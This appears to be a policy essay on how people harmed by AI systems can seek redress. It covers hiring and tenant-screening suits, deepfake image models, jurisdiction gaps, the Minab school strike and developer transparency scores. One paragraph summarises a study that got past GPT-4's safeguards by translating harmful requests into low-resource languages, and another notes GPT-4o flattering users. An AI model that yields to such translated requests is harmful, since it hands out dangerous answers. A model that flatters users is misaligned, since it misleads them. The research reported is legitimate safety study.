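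Workday argues that no evidence shows its AI ever scored the overwhelming majority of those who joined. It says applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This weakens the claim that the software caused the rejections. It also shows why applicants struggle to identify the cause, because a rejection looks the same whether or not software contributed to it.

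The employers hold much of the missing evidence. The court refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because the data belongs to the employers and is stored in accounts that Workday is not free to open. Workday says the data the applicants did obtain contains no ages, so their expert could not analyse age. An applicant may therefore have a valid claim against the supplier but need records from hundreds of employers to prove it.

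So far, the challenge has extended beyond the employers only to the company that sells the screening software. If a supplier had built such a tool on a model from OpenAI or Google, applicants would need another argument to reach the developer, because the employers would not have delegated any hiring to the developer.

In 2024 tenants settled a discrimination suit against SafeRent, which supplies software that scores prospective tenants. SafeRent agreed to pay about $2.3 million and, with limited exceptions, to stop scoring people who pay with housing vouchers. SafeRent produced the disputed score itself, so the tenants did not have to trace the fault to another company.

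### Models that nobody can recall

A developer can do little about sexual deepfakes once it has published a model's weights. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator released in October 2022, runs on a home computer. A month later Stability AI, the company behind the series, released a version trained on data it had filtered to remove sexual images, but many users kept the old one. In August 2024 Runway, which had published version 1.5, removed it from the hosting site Hugging Face, but other people's copies remained available.

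People can adapt such a model to produce a particular person's face. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute found nearly 35,000 downloadable variants made to imitate identifiable people, 96% of them women. Users had downloaded these variants almost 15 million times. Making one can take as few as 20 photographs.

A woman who finds an AI-generated sexual image of herself can ask the platform showing it to take it down, but she can't tell from the image which model produced it. Pratt and Tanjaya found little evidence that anyone tracks how people use open models.

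Hosts and payment firms still have some power. Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, lost its card processor in May 2025 and banned models of real people the same month. New laws against such images were also approaching, so losing the processor may not have been the only reason for the ban. In July the news site 404 Media reported that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. The ban made the models harder to find and profit from but could not delete them.

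The drawback of relying on payment firms is that they aren't accountable to voters and rarely explain their decisions. In the summer of 2025, their pressure led the game stores Steam and Itch.io to remove or hide adult games, many of them legal.

### Outside the developer's reach

The EU requires most foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU, whom regulators can contact. The requirement works because developers want access to a large market. If a small country passed the same law, developers might ignore it or withdraw.

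Even people in a large market may have no way to reach the developer. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek how it used Italians' data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, but people could still download its open-weight models.

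Language is another barrier, because a developer that has little training data in a language probably also has few staff who can read a complaint in it. GPT-4's safeguards were weaker in such languages too. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. By trying several of these languages, they got harmful answers to 79% of the requests, compared with under 1% in English. Later models may do better.

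Courts outside a company's home country can sometimes hear claims against it. In April 2025 Kenya's High Court ruled that it could hear a case against Meta over Facebook posts that allegedly fuelled killings in Ethiopia. Meta had argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it. The case concerns a social network rather than an AI model, and the claimants could point to a moderation centre in Nairobi. Many AI developers have no comparable operation in the countries where people use their models.

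### The school in Minab

Anthropic does not offer Claude in Iran, so people there cannot sign up for an account or agree to its terms. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, a US missile hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. It was the deadliest reported strike of the war, according to *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026). Counts vary, with a UN mission reporting 157 deaths and other estimates putting the number of children killed at 120 or more. In September the mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in Minab and in a second strike (*UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, Associated Press, 2026).

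The American military was using Maven, a targeting system made by the data company Palantir. Maven reportedly ran Claude. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Chennamkulath (2026) explains in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* that the site had changed, but the military had not adequately updated its intelligence record.

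Officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review told Bloomberg that the strike on an Iranian school resulted from flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a newsletter hostile to the US government, summarises these findings, but its headline overstates them by naming only AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

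None of this establishes whether Claude helped to select the school, summarised documents about other targets, or had no part in this strike. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that he did not know. He added that the military's use of Claude had not broken Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision. The retired general David Petraeus also believes that a human made the final decision in this case.

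Even if they are right, a person can approve a target because a model has presented it convincingly. The military struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, so people may have had little time to check each one. The old intelligence record matters just as much, because if it still described what used to stand there, a model could have worked perfectly and still recommended the school. Retraining Claude would not have corrected the record, though a system that flagged old data might have prompted someone to check.

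The bereaved families cannot find out which explanation is true. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). Iran's government has demanded accountability for the use of Maven and Claude, according to International Business Times' *Iran Accuses US Of Using Palantir And Anthropic AI In War* (2026). But the UN mission accuses that government of committing crimes against humanity on its own people, so the families may not trust it to represent them.

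American law generally bars suits against the government over combat, and contractors can often claim some of that protection, though they sometimes lose. In 2024 a jury awarded three Iraqis $42 million against CACI, which had supplied interrogators to the Abu Ghraib prison. The men had sued 16 years earlier and could describe what had happened to them there, whereas the Minab families do not know whether Claude handled any information about the school. The EU AI Act doesn't help the families, because it exempts systems used only for military purposes.

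### What developers disclose about affected people

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a regular study by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on whether they publish 100 kinds of information about their main model. The first edition's list, reproduced in *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024), included "Affected individuals" and "Redress mechanism". *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) reported that no developer then published significant information about how users could seek redress for harm.

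Neither item appears in the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). The item closest to a complaints channel is "Does the developer disclose a way to submit user feedback?" To earn the point, a developer must also summarise the main kinds of feedback it receives. It could do both without accepting complaints from non-users.

Two other items, both in the impact category, would help people trace a model. One covers "the top-5 external products or services using the model", and the other covers the five largest government contracts. The table shows the points six companies earned in the three most relevant categories and the average for all 13 companies in the study.

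| Company | Usage data (5 items) | Impact (7 items) | Monitoring after release (7 items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Google | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Meta | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of 13 companies | 25% | 29% | 43% |

The average total score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. A harder test may explain part of the fall, since 55 of the 100 items were new and the researchers made others stricter. But they also found that some companies had stopped publishing information they used to disclose.

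A high score means that a company publishes information, not that it handles complaints well. Even IBM, which scored 95 overall, says it lacks information from deployers about how they use its models, so a developer can disclose everything it knows and still know very little about the people its model affects.

### Is the deployer the right company to ask?

There is a good case for sending complaints to the deployer. A benefits agency knows the rules for each benefit, has the claimant's file and can reverse a refusal. It also chose to use the software. OpenAI could not decide whether a particular man qualifies for disability payments, and he may not want it to see his medical records. Some deployers would avoid responsibility for their own choices if they could send dissatisfied people to the developer. The court in Mobley's case similarly left employers responsible for the criteria they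 set.

This works well when the fault lies in how a deployer used the model, but badly when the same fault appears in many deployers' products. Suppose a model inserts a false diagnosis into one in 2,000 medical letters, and 100 clinics each use it for 1,000 letters a year. Together they would send about 50 false diagnoses a year, but around nine in ten clinics would have one or none. A clinic that found one could correct the letter and reasonably treat the error as a fluke. Only someone who received the complaints from all the clinics would see the pattern.

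When employers share software, an ordinary mistake can also keep an applicant out of work for a long time. Suppose ten employers each have a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a well-qualified applicant. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is about one in 10 million. If all ten use the same model with the same settings and it scores her CV the same way each time, the chance is 20%. The real chance is somewhere in between, because employers set different criteria and people read some of the applications. But even if one employer gave her a fair hearing, the other nine would still receive the same score.

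Deployers also cannot fix some faults in a model. When GPT-4o began to flatter people, only OpenAI could restore the earlier version. A deployer can switch models, but the fault remains for everyone else.

The deployer should therefore usually hear from an affected person first and should correct that person's case. The developer needs to hear about faults that could recur elsewhere. Pratt and Tanjaya suggest a similar division for information about how people use models, with deployers well placed to collect it and developers to combine it.

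### Duties to name, forward and decide

One proposal is to make deployers name their suppliers. American credit law already imposes such a duty. A landlord who rejects a tenant because of a screening agency's report must give the tenant the agency's name and contact details, and the tenant can dispute errors with the agency. Lawmakers could require the same when an AI model contributes to a refusal, and require the supplier to name the developer.

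Companies may object to naming their supplier on the grounds that the choice is a trade secret. Software can also use several models and change them often, so a deployer would need to record which one it used for each decision. Naming the supplier could also mislead a rejected job applicant if the employer's settings caused the rejection. These drawbacks seem manageable for decisions about jobs, homes and benefits, where deployers should be keeping records anyway. They would be harder to justify for every email a chatbot helps to write.

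Another proposal would require companies to pass complaints on to their suppliers. Some laws include similar duties. When a tenant disputes an entry in a screening report, the screening agency generally has five business days to notify whoever supplied the information. Under EU law, distributors of medical devices must immediately forward patients' reports of suspected incidents to the manufacturer. The EU AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to tell the provider about serious incidents. If the provider rents its model from another company, the provider would also need a duty to pass the report on so that it reaches the developer.

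Forwarded complaints may contain health records or other private details, so deployers would have to remove whatever the developer doesn't need. Small firms would need to pay for this work. Developers could also receive many reports about errors they did not cause. Deployers may hesitate to put their mistakes in writing, and Pratt and Tanjaya found that fear of legal scrutiny already discourages companies from disclosing harm.

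An ombudsman could take over some of the work of tracing a fault. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, suggested in 2023 that the government explore an AI ombudsman. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service is a possible template. Consumers use it for free, financial firms fund it through a levy and case fees, and its decisions bind the firm if the consumer accepts them. An AI ombudsman with similar powers could order a letting agency to reveal which software it had used, then ask the developer about the model.

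Financial firms complain that they can owe a fee even when they win, and that claims companies submit too many weak cases to the ombudsman service. A software start-up might be less able to afford those fees than a bank. An ombudsman that decides individual cases might also compensate 50 patients without ever requiring the developer to fix the model, unless the law let it investigate patterns across cases. A national ombudsman would struggle to enforce a decision against a developer with no office in the country, or to get records from an army.
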